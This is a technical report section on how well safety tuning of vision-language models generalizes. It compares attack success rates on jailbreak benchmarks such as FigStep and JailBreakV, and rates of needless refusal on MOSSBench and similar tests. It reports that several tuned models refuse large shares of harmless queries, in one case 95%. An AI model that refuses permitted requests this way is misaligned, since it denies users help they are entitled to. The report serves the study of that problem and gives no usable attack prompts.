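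## Measuring the gain at growing distance from the training data

A rewording test covers only new versions of requests from one dataset. Users also ask about other subjects, send other kinds of pictures, and sometimes want a location in the picture instead of a written answer. To measure how far the effect of a tuning set generalizes, a developer needs to run, before and after tuning, tests that differ from the training data in known ways.

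### Five levels of held-out data

| Kept out of the tuning set | Example | What a gain supports |
|---|---|---|
| The test items | VLGuard's test split | The model did more than memorise its training items |
| A harm category | privacy, while the other categories stay in | The effect reaches a subject without training examples, in items of the same style |
| The whole dataset | FigStep, for a model tuned on VLGuard | The effect doesn't depend on one dataset's pictures and wording |
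| The whole domain | robot safety, for a model tuned on direct harm and social bias | The effect reaches a kind of harm and a setting that the training data lacked |
| The form of the risk or of the output | a danger that develops over a conversation, or a box in the picture instead of a sentence | The effect doesn't depend on how the training data presented risks and refusals |

A test further down the table isn't always harder. After post-hoc tuning on VLGuard, MiniGPT-v2 still answered 12.37% of the items in VLGuard's own Unsafe subset, but only 2.00% of those in FigStep, which other researchers built. A low attack success rate on an outside benchmark may therefore just mean that the benchmark is easy for a tuned model. A test can also be new in several ways at once, so the developer should list every difference from the training data instead of assigning it a single level.

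Tests also start from different baselines, which makes gains in percentage points hard to compare. One remedy is to calculate the share of failures that tuning removed:

R = (F_before − F_after) / F_before

F is the share of harmful items that the model fails under the test's own rule, and R is the share of those failures that tuning removes. If F falls from 80% to 20%, R is 75%. A fall from 20% to 5% gives the same R, although the gain is 15 points instead of 60. R means little when the backbone hardly fails. Untuned Qwen3-VL-8B failed about one of 265 items on SPA-VL's test, so a single response could move R from 0% to 100%. R also doesn't count needless refusals, so it always has to appear beside results on harmless items.

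### Unseen items and unseen categories

R is 99% for the tuned LLaVA-v1.5-7B and 94% for MiniGPT-v2 on harmful queries about safe pictures from VLGuard's own test split. MiniGPT-v2's attack success rate (ASR) fell from 88.17% to 5.19%. These results rule out simple memorisation, but they don't show whether the models recognise harm or rely on the wording shortcut that Chen and colleagues later found in the same data.

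Zong and colleagues also tested a category that was missing from the training data. They drew two samples of 500 images from VLGuard, one from the whole training set and one from the set without its privacy items. They tuned LLaVA-v1.5-7B with LoRA on each sample, together with 5,000 ordinary items. The model tuned without privacy items still had an ASR of zero on the privacy-related pictures in VLGuard's Unsafe subset.

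The refusals of privacy queries weren't tied to the subjects in the training data. But GPT-4V wrote the privacy queries under the same instructions as all the others, so they probably begin with the same words. A model that refuses queries beginning with "share" would also refuse privacy queries that begin that way. To find out whether the refusals depend on the opening words, a developer would have to reword the privacy queries and add harmless questions about the same pictures.

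Leaving out one category also gives only one result, and the model might have done worse on another category. Because the dataset is small and LoRA training takes little compute, a developer can leave out each category in turn and report the worst result along with the average.

Ding and colleagues ran a more demanding version with their Multi-Image Safety (MIS) data. They removed privacy and self-harm from the training set, then tested both categories on MIS and VLSBench, and privacy on MM-SafetyBench too. They report that the safety gains carried over to both categories. Shared wording is a less likely explanation here than in the VLGuard experiment because VLSBench and MM-SafetyBench are separate datasets from MIS. But shared wording isn't ruled out, since Jing Shao worked on both MIS and VLSBench, and the first step in building MIS was to extract unsafe elements from existing safety benchmarks.

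In both experiments, the safety-tuning data left out the category being tested, but the backbones' developers may have covered privacy and self-harm in earlier training. If so, the tuning could have restored refusals learned then, instead of extending newly learned refusals to the missing category. Testing the backbone on that category shows how often it already refuses, but not how easily it could be trained to refuse more.

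### Unseen datasets, with and without pictures

All the LLaVA models that Zong and colleagues tuned on VLGuard had an attack success rate of zero on FigStep, down from at least 90% before tuning. VLGuard has no items built like FigStep's, so the tuning affected requests from outside its own dataset. It is less clear how much the models learned about harm, because all 500 FigStep pictures come with the same instruction, and a model could get a perfect score by refusing that instruction alone. Testing the models on the same instruction with harmless lists printed in the same way, such as things to pack for a holiday, would show whether they refuse it regardless of what the list contains.

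The gain was smaller on AdvBench, a text benchmark, when the tester told the model to begin its answer with words of agreement. The attack success rate (ASR) fell from 78.27% to 13.08%, a relative reduction of 83%.

The distance also depends on the training data. The table compares the attack success rate (ASR), in percent, after training on VLGuard and after training on Safety LLaMA, the text-only set that Zong and colleagues also tried. Each set was combined with the same 5,000 ordinary items.

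| Safety data | AdvBench, told to agree | VLGuard, harmful query | VLGuard, harmful picture | FigStep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.27 | 87.46 | 72.62 | 90.40 |
| Text only | 8.90 | 85.13 | 56.57 | 87.00 |
| VLGuard | 13.08 | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.00 |

The text-only data worked slightly better than VLGuard on text but hardly worked on FigStep. The two VLGuard columns exaggerate the difference between the datasets because they are in-distribution only for the model trained on VLGuard. FigStep is the fairest column for comparing the datasets' effect on images because it is out-of-distribution for both.

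Text-only data doesn't always fail on FigStep. Ding and colleagues tuned LLaVA-v1.5-13B on a different text-only set, with an all-black picture attached to every item, and the ASR on FigStep fell from 50.0% to 3.6%. With InternVL2.5-8B, the same approach lowered it only from 38.8% to 30.6%. The black picture may have helped LLaVA to refuse when a picture was present, but the data and model size also differed from the earlier experiment.

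The two experiments also scored responses differently. Zong and colleagues matched refusal phrases and measured an ASR of 92.90% on FigStep for the untuned 13B model, while Ding and colleagues used Llama Guard 3 and measured 50.0% for what appears to be the same model. Results from the two experiments therefore can't be compared directly, but the comparison before and after tuning is still valid within each one.

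### A new domain and a new kind of output

Shayegani and colleagues label each test by what they kept out of training. They use 15,401 harmful questions, each in a text version and a point-or-box version. Of these, 659 come from VLSU and concern direct harm, 14,578 come from BBQ-V and concern social stereotypes, and 164 come from Asimov-2.0, a robot-safety benchmark.

Training used VLSU's training split and a collection of group photographs, but nothing from BBQ-V or Asimov-2.0. The mixture for Qwen3-VL-8B had only 120 refusals, 100 to requests for a box and 20 to requests for text, along with well over a thousand harmless items and 1,548 ordinary localisation tasks. The table shows how often the model refused harmful requests for a box.

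| Test | Kept out of training | Before | After | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLSU | test items | 9.7% | 96.5% | 96% |
| BBQ-V | dataset | 15.0% | 92.8% | 92% |
| Asimov-2.0 | domain | 4.9% | 68.9% | 67% |

The gain shrinks as the test data gets further from the training data, but it remains large. On Asimov-2.0, the original model refused 45.7% of requests for text, and the tuned model refused a higher percentage of requests for a box.

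BBQ-V is closer to the training data than the label "held-out dataset" suggests. The researchers turned the group photographs into training questions in BBQ-V's style, so only the pictures in BBQ-V were new to the model. A bias benchmark with another type of question would be a harder test at the same level.

Asimov-2.0 is further from the training data overall, but part of it is also similar to that data. The tuned model refused 97.2% of the requests whose target was a person, 59.0% of those about harm to the robot and 64.0% of those about property. These percentages are consistent with groups of 36, 78 and 50 requests, which means the model refused only about 61% of the 128 requests that did not target a person. The same model would have scored higher on a benchmark with more human targets and lower on one about property alone. With so few requests, the overall refusal rate of 68.9% also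 has a margin of error of about 7 points.

A new kind of output mattered more than a new domain. Shayegani and colleagues retrained the model without the safety data in one form or the other:

| Refusals in training | VLSU, box | Asimov-2.0, box | VLSU, text | Asimov-2.0, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (backbone) | 9.7% | 4.9% | 78.0% | 45.7% |
| 20, text only | 1.8% | 3.0% | 86.5% | 63.4% |
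| 100, box only | 94.2% | 71.3% | 95.6% | 84.8% |
| Both | 96.5% | 68.9% | 92.9% | 79.9% |

The model trained on text refusals became safer on robot questions, a domain absent from its training data, as long as it answered in text. On box requests, however, it scored below the backbone even on VLSU, a source of its training data. The model trained on box refusals did far better on box requests from the new domain (71.3%).

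The two versions had different numbers of refusals, so the comparison isn't exact. Shayegani and colleagues point out that training on 20 text refusals was enough to raise text refusals on VLSU and Asimov-2.0, which suggests that the number of refusals wasn't the main problem, but training on 100 text refusals would show whether that's right.

Training on box refusals made the model refuse more in text as well, perhaps because the backbone could already refuse in text and needed little extra training to do so more often. Training on text refusals had less effect on box refusals. The model had rarely refused to draw a box, and the ordinary localisation tasks in the mixture all trained it to comply. However, the version trained only on box refusals also refused many more harmless questions, so its higher text scores partly reflect a general increase in refusals.

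An evaluation of boxes also needs to test whether the model can still locate objects. An empty or irrelevant box counts as a refusal, so a model that has lost this ability can look safe. The tuned model scored 65.4% on PointArena, a general localisation benchmark, compared with 65.5% before tuning, so lost ability does not explain its refusals. When the researchers removed all training examples with coordinates, the score fell to 6.7%, and a high refusal rate from that version would be little evidence of safety.

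Released models have the same weakness. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 86.0% of the Asimov-2.0 questions in text but 39.6% when asked to mark the answer. The five untuned models refused, on average, 43.8% of the questions in text and 12.7% when asked for points or boxes. A system prompt telling Qwen3-VL-8B to refuse dangerous requests raised its refusal rate for boxes from 4.9% to 8.5%. A prompt that also gave it placeholder coordinates to use when refusing raised the rate to 11.0%. The gain from tuning was much larger than the gain from either prompt.

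A model may identify a problem with a request and still comply. VisionReasoner-7B writes out its reasoning before it gives coordinates. Before tuning, this reasoning supported refusal on 64.5% of the BBQ-V requests, but the model marked a target in more than 99% of them. A test that scored only the reasoning would have missed most of these failures. After tuning, the model refused 95.8% of the requests.

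Gemini 3.5 Flash judged all the responses and was also one of the five models tested. It gave itself low scores, with refusal rates of 3.7% to 7.7% for points and boxes, so favouritism is not an obvious worry. Its judging errors could still affect every row, and people would need to check a sample from each domain to estimate those errors.

### Risks that depend on two pictures

Harm that arises only from combining two pictures is a new form of risk for a model tuned on single pictures. For example, a picture of a camera and one of a bedroom are each harmless, but together with a neutral sentence they can amount to a request for help with secret filming. In the main MIS test, 1,675 items have pictures that show an explicitly harmful object and 510 do not. Another 100 items use real photographs instead of generated images.

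Most open models that Ding and colleagues tested gave unsafe responses to about 80% to 95% of the generated items. GPT-4o gave unsafe responses to 46.2% of the items with a harmful object and to 65.3% of those without. Phi-3.5-Vision gave unsafe responses to only 26.2% of the items with a harmful object, but another 26.1% of its responses were irrelevant or incomplete, so its low unsafe rate partly reflects a failure to understand the task. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

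After tuning on MIS, almost all of InternVL2.5-8B's failures disappeared. The table shows the share of harmful items that the model failed, first on MIS's own test and then on tests by other researchers, using each benchmark's own definition of failure.

| Test | Before | After | Failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIS, harmful object shown | 80.1% | 0.2% | over 99% |
| MIS, no harmful object | 84.5% | 0.2% | over 99% |
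| MIS, real photographs | 76.0% | 0.0% | 100% |
| FigStep | 38.8% | 0.6% | 98% |
| JailBreakV, 280 items | 18.6% | 3.2% | 83% |
| SIUO | 75.2% | 28.7% | 62% |
| MSSBench, unsafe situations | 97.0% | 60.0% | 38% |

This model had already seen the two-picture format in training. The first two rows show that it learned to handle more neutral wording than it was trained on, but they are otherwise close to an in-distribution test because the same pipeline made the training and test data. The real photographs add a new picture source, but with no failures in 100 items, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3%.

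The last two rows, SIUO and MSSBench, test requests that look harmless but can be dangerous in combination with a single picture. The model improved on both but still missed 60% of the unsafe MSSBench situations. These benchmarks require similar reasoning to MIS, and perhaps more knowledge of the world, so reporting only the MIS scores would have greatly overstated how well the model recognizes dangerous situations.

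MIS also has no harmless pairs of pictures, so a model that warned the user whenever it received two pictures would get a perfect score. MSSBench includes safe situations, but only with single pictures. The tuned InternVL helped in 87.7% of those situations, down from 99.7% before tuning, so it became more cautious but didn't warn about everything.

After tuning on two-picture data, the gap between how often the model warned in unsafe and safe situations widened from 2.7 to 27.7 points. Tuning on VLGuard's single pictures with reasoned responses gave a gap of 23.8 points. The difference of about four points is too small to show that a model learns more about situations from two-picture data than from one-picture data.

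### Risks that develop during a conversation

In the benchmarks so far, the model gets a whole request at once. *DailySafe* (Deng, Rong and colleagues, 2026) tests models on conversations about ordinary tasks in which an earlier step makes a later one dangerous. In one, a user prepares raw chicken on a cutting board and later asks about cutting tomatoes on the same board. The user means no harm and the board looks empty in the last picture, so the model has to remember the chicken and suggest washing the board.

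DailySafe has 195 such cases in ten areas of daily life, including food, health, travel and finance. Each has three or four user messages and one to three pictures. The researchers took topics from real conversations with chatbots and hazards from sources such as public-health guidelines. A language model drafted the dialogues, and human reviewers checked that each hazard was real, that the final request looked harmless and that the earlier messages were needed to see the danger.

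The safety rate is the share of cases in which the model handled the specific risk once it had enough evidence, without giving unsafe advice in any message. A refusal, a general warning, or a correction after unsafe advice does not count. The helpfulness rate is the share of cases in which the model gave useful help with the user's task. Claude Opus 5.5 judged both, using a written note for each case that described the hazard and the safe response.

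Deng and colleagues applied five safety methods to two versions of Qwen3-VL-8B. Three of the methods train the model on a safety dataset (VLGuard, MIS or TiS). SafeGRPO is a reinforcement learning method that rewards responses by fixed rules. EchoSafe stores lessons from earlier cases and adds relevant ones to the prompt, without training the model. The table gives percentages averaged over three runs.

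| Method | Instruct, safe | Instruct, helpful | Thinking, safe | Thinking, helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.91 | 3.93 | 6.15 | 8.38 |
| VLGuard | 1.88 | 0.34 | 1.20 | 0.34 |
| MIS | 1.20 | 2.05 | 1.88 | 2.22 |
| TiS | 7.86 | 6.15 | 7.69 | 5.98 |
| SafeGRPO | 4.27 | 4.96 | 5.13 | 6.67 |
| EchoSafe | 7.86 | 7.69 | 12.99 | 10.43 |

VLGuard and MIS lowered the safety rate of both models. The best result, 12.99%, came from EchoSafe, which does not use fine-tuning. The best fine-tuned model, with TiS, reached 7.86%, so tuning removed only about 5% of the failures.

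One percentage point is about two cases. After tuning on VLGuard, the Instruct model's safe responses fell from roughly six cases to four, which could be chance. The Thinking model's fall from 12 cases to about two is less likely to be chance. The loss of helpfulness is even clearer, because both VLGuard models helped in fewer than one case per run on average. The untuned models already did so poorly that the table can't show how much these datasets would harm a model that handled the conversations well.

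Some of the decline may come from how the researchers applied the data. They describe tuning on the full VLGuard set but mention no additional harmless items, which VLGuard needs to prevent over-refusal. They also trained the Thinking model on VLGuard's original answers, which contain no reasoning, so it may have stopped reasoning before it answered. TiS, which includes reasoning, did better on both models. A run with VLGuard, extra harmless conversations and added reasoning would show whether the data or the training recipe caused the decline.

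The format of the conversation doesn't seem to be the main obstacle for these two models. With all the messages and pictures in one request, the safety rate was 3.59% for Instruct and 5.13% for Thinking. Replacing the pictures with human-written descriptions raised the rate for 14 of the 16 models in the study, but both small Qwen models stayed below 10%, failing to act on the relevant facts even when they had them in words. Training on refusal data is unlikely to fix this, because the right response is usually to help with one step changed.

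### How frontier models do on the same conversations

Untuned frontier models did vastly better than the tuned 8B models:

| Model | Safe | Helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 92.65% | 94.53% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 92.48% | 94.53% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 83.42% | 84.96% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 82.91% | 87.52% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 81.71% | 85.30% |
| Kimi-K3 | 71.97% | 77.78% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 55.04% | 60.51% |

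Here "untuned" means only that Deng and colleagues added no safety method. The companies' safety training may explain part of the scores, and so may better vision, memory and general knowledge. The study can't separate these causes, but it shows that a current model can handle most of the cases.

Claude Opus 5.5, the top scorer, is also the judge. It leads GPT-6 Sol by 0.17 points, or a third of a case, so even a slight bias towards its own responses could decide first place. Its safety judgements matched people's in 269 of 300 randomly sampled conversations, but the published figures don't show whether it agreed with people less often about its own responses.

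The judge's possible errors hardly affect the comparison with the small models. Even if all 31 disagreements were safe conversations that the judge had wrongly failed, the error rate would be about 10%, which would raise Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct from about 3% to only about 13%. Errors of that size would matter more when comparing the tuning methods, because most of the differences between them are smaller than 10 percentage points.

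The strongest models were much more likely to advise going ahead when the danger was removed. In 60 cases, the researchers changed one earlier message so that the danger disappeared, while the last request and all the pictures stayed the same. Claude Opus 5.5 advised going ahead in 3.3% of the dangerous versions and 73.3% of the safe ones, and GPT-6 Sol did so in 17.2% and 85.0%. This is the conversational equivalent of a contrast pair, and running the same test on the tuned 8B models would show whether TiS had taught them to notice the risk or just to warn more often.

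### Reading a results table by distance

Papers that compare tuning sets often print one row per training set and one column per benchmark, with an average at the end. Some benchmarks can be closer to the training data than others, and a benchmark's distance can change with the training set. In the main results for ContraSafe-VL, Wu and colleagues report the share of harmless responses on eight benchmarks. They first trained each backbone on ContraSafe-VL with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then trained the resulting model further on preference data from one of five sources. The following table shows what each model's training data shares with each benchmark.

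| Training | SPA-VL test | BeaverTails-V test | Other six benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ContraSafe-VL, SFT | shared picture source | shared picture source | outside datasets |
| then RLHF-V or MM-RLHF | shared picture source | shared picture source | outside datasets |
| then SPA-VL | in-distribution | shared picture source | outside datasets |
| then BeaverTails-V | shared picture source | in-distribution | outside datasets |
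| then ContraSafe-VL | shared picture source | shared picture source | outside datasets |

The other six are MM-SafetyBench, Hades, VLSBench, VLSU, JailBreakV and SIUO. They are outside datasets only relative to the listed training data, not to the backbones' earlier training. The table has no in-distribution test for ContraSafe-VL. This is unusual for a paper that introduces a training set, and it makes the results more informative.

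For Qwen2-VL-7B, SFT raised the average over the two nearer tests from 72.5% to 92.6%, removing 73% of the failures. On the six outside datasets, it raised the average from 71.1% to 85.3%, removing 49% of the failures. The gain was smaller on the outside datasets, as in the grounding study.

Even the average over the outside datasets hides large differences:

| Benchmark | Before | After SFT | Change in points |
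|---|---|---|---|
| Hades | 33.20 | 93.87 | +60.67 |
| MM-SafetyBench | 72.18 | 94.56 | +22.38 |
| VLSU | 77.78 | 91.77 | +13.99 |
| SIUO | 91.16 | 94.58 | +3.42 |
| VLSBench | 80.05 | 82.78 | +2.73 |
| JailBreakV | 72.50 | 54.29 | −18.21 |
| Average of all eight benchmarks | 71.49 | 87.14 | +15.65 |

Almost half of the rise in the overall average comes from Hades, a benchmark of image-based attacks, while the model became much less safe on JailBreakV. InternVL3.5-8B shows the same pattern. Its average rose from 80.84% to 88.98%, but its JailBreakV score fell from 72.50% to 62.86%. A developer choosing by the average would have released a model that was easier to jailbreak than the original.

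ContraSafe-VL may contain too few examples that resemble jailbreaks. The queries in its contrast pairs sound harmless without the picture, whereas most JailBreakV items put the attack in the text. The later preference training reversed the drop. Qwen2-VL reached 85.00% on JailBreakV with ContraSafe-VL's preference pairs and 82.86% with MM-RLHF's.

On the newer Qwen3-VL-8B, the same SFT data instead lowered the average from 92.03% to 90.52%. Scores fell on six of the eight benchmarks, though JailBreakV rose slightly from 60.00% to 63.21%. The backbone was already safe by this measure, and the target responses came from nine other models, so imitating them may have made it less safe. Preference training with ContraSafe-VL then raised the average to 96.35%. More than half of that gain over the backbone came from JailBreakV, where SPA-VL's preference data led to an even higher score (84.29%,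 against 79.64% with ContraSafe-VL).

A results table is easier to judge if it reports results for the near and outside datasets separately, along with the worst change on any single benchmark. For Qwen2-VL after SFT, the change is +20.1 points on the near datasets, +14.2 points on the outside datasets, and −18.2 points on the worst benchmark.

### Why the same model scores 92% and 3%

Before any added tuning, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct averages 92.03% on Wu and colleagues' eight benchmarks and 2.91% on DailySafe. These safety figures, both from studies published in 2026, differ so much because they measure different things.

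Wu and colleagues' judge, SingGuard-8B, only checked whether a response was harmless, so a response can pass even if it declines, misses the point or gives bland advice. Such responses would normally fail DailySafe, which requires the model to identify a particular hazard and address it. In the cutting-board case, for example, cheerful advice about slicing tomatoes fails, although a guard model would ordinarily classify it as harmless.

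Such a change of rule can have a large effect, as with the two VLSBench scores given earlier for untuned Qwen2-VL-7B, which differed by 66 points.

DailySafe also scores each conversation as a whole. If a model passed each of four responses independently with a probability of 92.03%, it would pass all four about 72% of the time. Requiring every response to pass could therefore explain a drop of about 20 points, but the actual drop is almost 90. The rest must come from the stricter rule and from the task, in which the user has a harmless goal and the evidence of danger is in an earlier message.

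The two scores are compatible. The first indicates that the model seldom produces harmful material when someone asks for it, except under jailbreaks, and the second that the model gives poor guidance to a person who is about to make a dangerous mistake without knowing it. Scoring the DailySafe responses with SingGuard-8B as well would show how much of the 89-point gap comes from the scoring rule and how much from the conversations.

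## Counting needless refusals outside the training data

A model can do better on most of the tests described so far just by refusing more queries of every kind, so a developer also has to count how often it refuses harmless ones. Those harmless queries need to be held out as carefully as the harmful ones. VLGuard's harmless test queries come from the same distribution as its training data, so a model tuned on VLGuard that rarely refuses them may only have learned to answer queries of that kind.

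### One tuned model, three sets of harmless queries

Chen and colleagues tested the VLGuard-tuned LLaVA-v1.5-7B on harmless queries from two datasets before rewording any of them. Zong and colleagues had earlier tested the same model on XSTest's harmless questions. The table shows the percentage of queries the model refused.

| Harmless queries | Untuned | After mixed tuning on VLGuard |
|---|---|---|
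| VLGuard test set | 0.36 | 4.48 |
| XSTest, text only | 8.8 | 17.6 |
| SPA-VL test set | 14.72 | 68.68 |

The last row probably overstates the problem, because some of the SPA-VL queries may not be harmless. SPA-VL has two test sets of 265 items each. *ETA* (2024), a paper on making VLMs safer without retraining them, describes the sets as labelled "Harm" and "Help". The percentages from Chen and colleagues fit a set of 265 (68.68% is 182 queries), and they more likely used the Help set, called HelpEval, because they were testing for needless refusals.

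But Zhang and colleagues, who made SPA-VL, designed HelpEval to compare how helpful two safe responses are. It consists mainly of requests to follow an instruction or give an opinion, and they built it much like the harmful set. They even warn the judge model that the user's question may be harmful.

The untuned model's refusals also suggest that some of these supposedly harmless queries are harmful, since it refused 14.72% of them but only 5.66% of VLGuard's harmful queries. Even if all 39 queries it refused were harmful and the tuned model refused them too, the tuned model would still have refused 143 of the other 226, or 63%. Some of those 226 may also be harmful, so people would have to label the whole set before using 68.68% as an over-refusal rate.

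### Queries that only look harmful

*MOSSBench* (2024) has three kinds of harmless query, illustrated here with invented examples:

| Kind | Why a model might refuse | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Exaggerated risk | something in the picture looks more dangerous than it is | a toy water pistol, and a question about the right age for it |
| Negated harm | something harmful appears, but the request opposes it | an anti-smoking poster, and a request for a better slogan |
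| Counterintuitive interpretation | an unlikely reading of the request would be harmful | a wedding couple, and a question about where to shoot them, meaning with a camera |

Judging by published results, there are 100 queries of each kind and about 244 harmful counterparts, which a model should refuse. Evaluators can use the counterparts to check whether a model that refuses few harmless queries also answers harmful ones.

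VLSU also has items whose picture and text together have a harmless intent, though some of the pictures are borderline. For their study of text and box answers, Shayegani and colleagues took such items from VLSU's test split and had Gemini 3.5 Flash rewrite them as 300 requests to identify something in the picture. They made another 300 controls from BBQ-V by adding neutral information that identifies the right person, so the model can answer without a stereotype.

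The tuning data for Qwen3-VL-8B included harmless items made in the same two ways, from VLSU's training split and from other photographs of groups. The table shows the percentage of harmless queries refused.

| Harmless queries | Answer form | Before tuning | After tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLSU | text | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| VLSU | box | 1.0 | 3.7 |
| BBQ-V | text | 1.3 | 2.3 |
| BBQ-V | box | 0.3 | 1.3 |
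| MOSSBench | text | 15.3 | 24.7 |

None of the four tuned models in the study refused more than 5.3% of the VLSU or BBQ-V controls. On MOSSBench, which was not used in training, the tuned Qwen3-VL refused 74 of the 300 harmless queries, up from 46 before tuning. The increase is too large to be chance, even if the two results are treated as separate samples (9.3 ± 6.4 points).

Refusals rose for two of the three kinds, from 17% to 28% for negated harm and from 9% to 26% for counterintuitive interpretation, but stayed at 20% for exaggerated risk. A developer who found this could add harmless training items of those two kinds, as long as they didn't come from MOSSBench.

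### Refusing 95% of harmless queries

*SafeGRPO* (Rong, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports much larger increases from several safety methods applied to Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. One of them, ECSO, involves no training and converts the picture into text when the model is in use. The first two columns of results are safety scores from 0 to 100, where higher is safer. The jailbreak score averages results on FigStep, VLGuard and MM-SafetyBench, and general ability is the average score on five ordinary benchmarks.

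| Method | Jailbreak tests | SIUO | MOSSBench, harmless queries refused | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.28 | 86.52 | 21.0% | 77.98 |
| VLGuard | 97.01 | 90.47 | 95.0% | 16.94 |
| TiS | 97.69 | 88.80 | 64.0% | 52.02 |
| ECSO | 95.68 | 89.34 | 26.3% | 78.04 |
| SafeGRPO | 99.02 | 94.31 | 20.0% | 78.75 |

The four methods are within 3.4 points of each other on the jailbreak tests, but their refusal rates on harmless queries differ widely. The 4B version of the model gave similar results, with refusals rising from 27.0% to 98.3% after VLGuard and to 68.7% after TiS, so the 8B figures are not a fluke of one training run.

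However, the VLGuard model had also become much worse at ordinary questions. Its score on ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, fell from 91.92% to 5.60%, well below chance. Rong and colleagues explain that the model stopped following the required answer format and overfitted to the safety data. They trained all the weights of the language model for three epochs and, as in the DailySafe study, apparently didn't mix in ordinary data or add reasoning to VLGuard's answers. Tuning LLaVA on VLGuard alone had not lowered its general scores. The 95.0% therefore applies to this combination of model and training recipe, and other developers who use VLGuard may well get a different figure.

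The judge, GPT-4o mini, had instructions to count a response as a refusal if it contained phrases such as "unfortunately" or "I'm sorry", which could misclassify a helpful answer that begins with an apology. Any direct attempt to answer counted as compliance, even if the answer was wrong.

Shayegani and colleagues cite the 95.0% and 64.0% to argue that their own rise to 24.7% is modest. The comparison is weak because they used a different judge and the Instruct version of the model. Their recipe also contains many harmless examples, while the only ones in the VLGuard run were apparently the harmless third of VLGuard itself.

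### How SafeGRPO rewards an answer

SafeGRPO uses reinforcement learning on about 3,000 items from VLGuard, SPA-VL and a text dataset whose queries Rong and colleagues rendered as images. GPT-5 scored the safety of each item's image, its text and the two together from 0 to 10, and gave its confidence in each score. Rong and colleagues labelled scores of 3 or below "unsafe" and scores of 7 or above "safe", and discarded items with a score in between or a confidence below 7.

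During training, the model has to describe the picture, label the picture, the text and the combination as safe or unsafe, and then answer or refuse. It writes eight responses to each query, and each response receives the reward

R = F · (0.5 · R_tag + 0.5 · R_behaviour)

F is 1 if the response has the required format and 0 otherwise. R_tag is 0 if the label for the combination is wrong. If that label is right, R_tag is 0.5, plus 0.25 for a correct label on the picture and 0.25 for a correct label on the text. R_behaviour is 1 only if the model labels the combination correctly and then answers a safe query or refuses an unsafe one.

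For a harmless query, a well-formatted response can therefore earn the following:

| Response | Reward |
|---|---|
| All three labels right, then an answer | 1 |
| All three labels right, then a refusal | 0.5 |
| Combination labelled unsafe, then a refusal | 0 |

This reward penalises needless refusals, unlike supervised training on refusals alone. But as in SaFeR-VLM, the model learns only from differences within a group of responses, so the reward can't correct a needless refusal if all eight responses wrongly label the combination unsafe.

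A program detects refusals by searching for words such as "sorry", "cannot" and "unsafe", so a good answer that warns the user about an unsafe step could lose half its reward. The reward doesn't measure whether an answer is helpful or true. The general benchmarks in the table suggest that keyword matching did no broad damage, but they wouldn't show whether the model had stopped adding useful warnings.

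The model trained with SafeGRPO refused three fewer harmless MOSSBench queries than the untuned model, too few to be good evidence that training made it less overcautious. Training did raise its safety scores without adding needless refusals. Rong and colleagues also trained versions with only one of the two rewards, but compared them only on safety benchmarks, so it is unclear which reward prevented over-refusal. Testing the untuned model with the same step-by-step instructions would show how much of the result depends on training.

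### Comparing the remedies

The next table compares refusals of harmless queries by the untuned backbone, the model safety-tuned without a given remedy, and the model safety-tuned with it. The tests and models differ between rows, so only figures within a row are comparable.

| Remedy | Test | Backbone | Without remedy | With remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 ordinary items added to VLGuard | XSTest | 8.8% | 58.4% | 19.2% |
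| 1,400 of the backbone's own correct answers | MOSSBench | 15.3% | 91.3% | 24.7% |
| Unlearning (RMU) instead of mixed tuning | SPA-VL | 14.7% | 68.7% | 18.1% |
| SafeGRPO instead of tuning on TiS | MOSSBench | 21.0% | 64.0% | 20.0% |

The first two rows give the clearest evidence, because only the harmless data changed. The ordinary items removed 79% of the refusals that tuning on VLGuard had added, and the backbone's own answers removed 88% of those added by Shayegani and colleagues' refusal data. The last two rows compare whole training methods. The unlearning row excludes the RMU model's irrelevant answers.

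To collect the 1,400 answers, Shayegani and colleagues gave harmless requests to the untuned Qwen3-VL and kept a response only if the model identified the right target and did not refuse. The model then trained on responses in its own style, which should disturb its existing behaviour less than another model's answers would. But no run used the same requests with answers from another source. The mixture also had almost 12 harmless items for every refusal, compared with about three per unsafe item for VLGuard with the 5,000 ordinary items, so the good result may have come from the amount of harmless data and not from who wrote the answers.

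This method also leaves out every harmless request that the backbone refuses, so it can preserve the backbone's good behaviour but supplies no corrections for its needless refusals. To correct those refusals, a developer would have to get helpful answers from people or another model.

As with VLGuard, adding harmless data made the model refuse fewer harmful requests. Without the 1,400 answers, it refused between 98.8% and 100% of the harmful requests in every test. With them, it refused 79.9% of the robot-safety requests in text and 68.9% of those for a box. A developer who looked only at harmful requests would have chosen the version trained without the answers, which refused 91.3% of MOSSBench's harmless queries.

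The harmless training examples also need to cover the form of answer the model will be asked for. When Shayegani and colleagues removed all the text-answer safety data but kept 400 harmless requests for a box, the model refused 55.0% of the harmless MOSSBench queries, which ask for text. It refused only 4.3% of the VLSU controls and 2.3% of the BBQ-V controls, which are harmless requests for a box, so testing on those controls alone would have missed the needless refusals of text queries.

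Contrast pairs have no comparable before-and-after figure. The 6.3% over-refusal reported for ContraSafe-VL was scored by a different judge, and no training run removed only the pairing. Training on such pairs should help in principle. To measure the effect, a developer could train on the same items with and without their partners and compare refusals on MOSSBench.

### Plotting safety against over-refusal

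These trade-offs are easier to see on a plot with the share of harmless queries refused on the horizontal axis and the share of harmful queries refused on the vertical axis. Each model or setting is one point, and the top left corner is ideal. The two sets of queries should resemble each other, as MOSSBench's do. The points below are for two models from the grounding study, both answering in text. The longer of the two safety prompts offers placeholder coordinates.

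| Model | Harmless refused | Harmful refused | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B, untuned | 15.3% | 73.8% | 58.5 |
| with a general safety prompt | 27.7% | 85.2% | 57.5 |
| with the longer prompt | 40.3% | 89.8% | 49.5 |
| tuned | 24.7% | 85.2% | 60.5 |
| VisionReasoner-7B, untuned | 2.3% | 48.0% | 45.7 |
| tuned | 13.0% | 80.3% | 67.3 |

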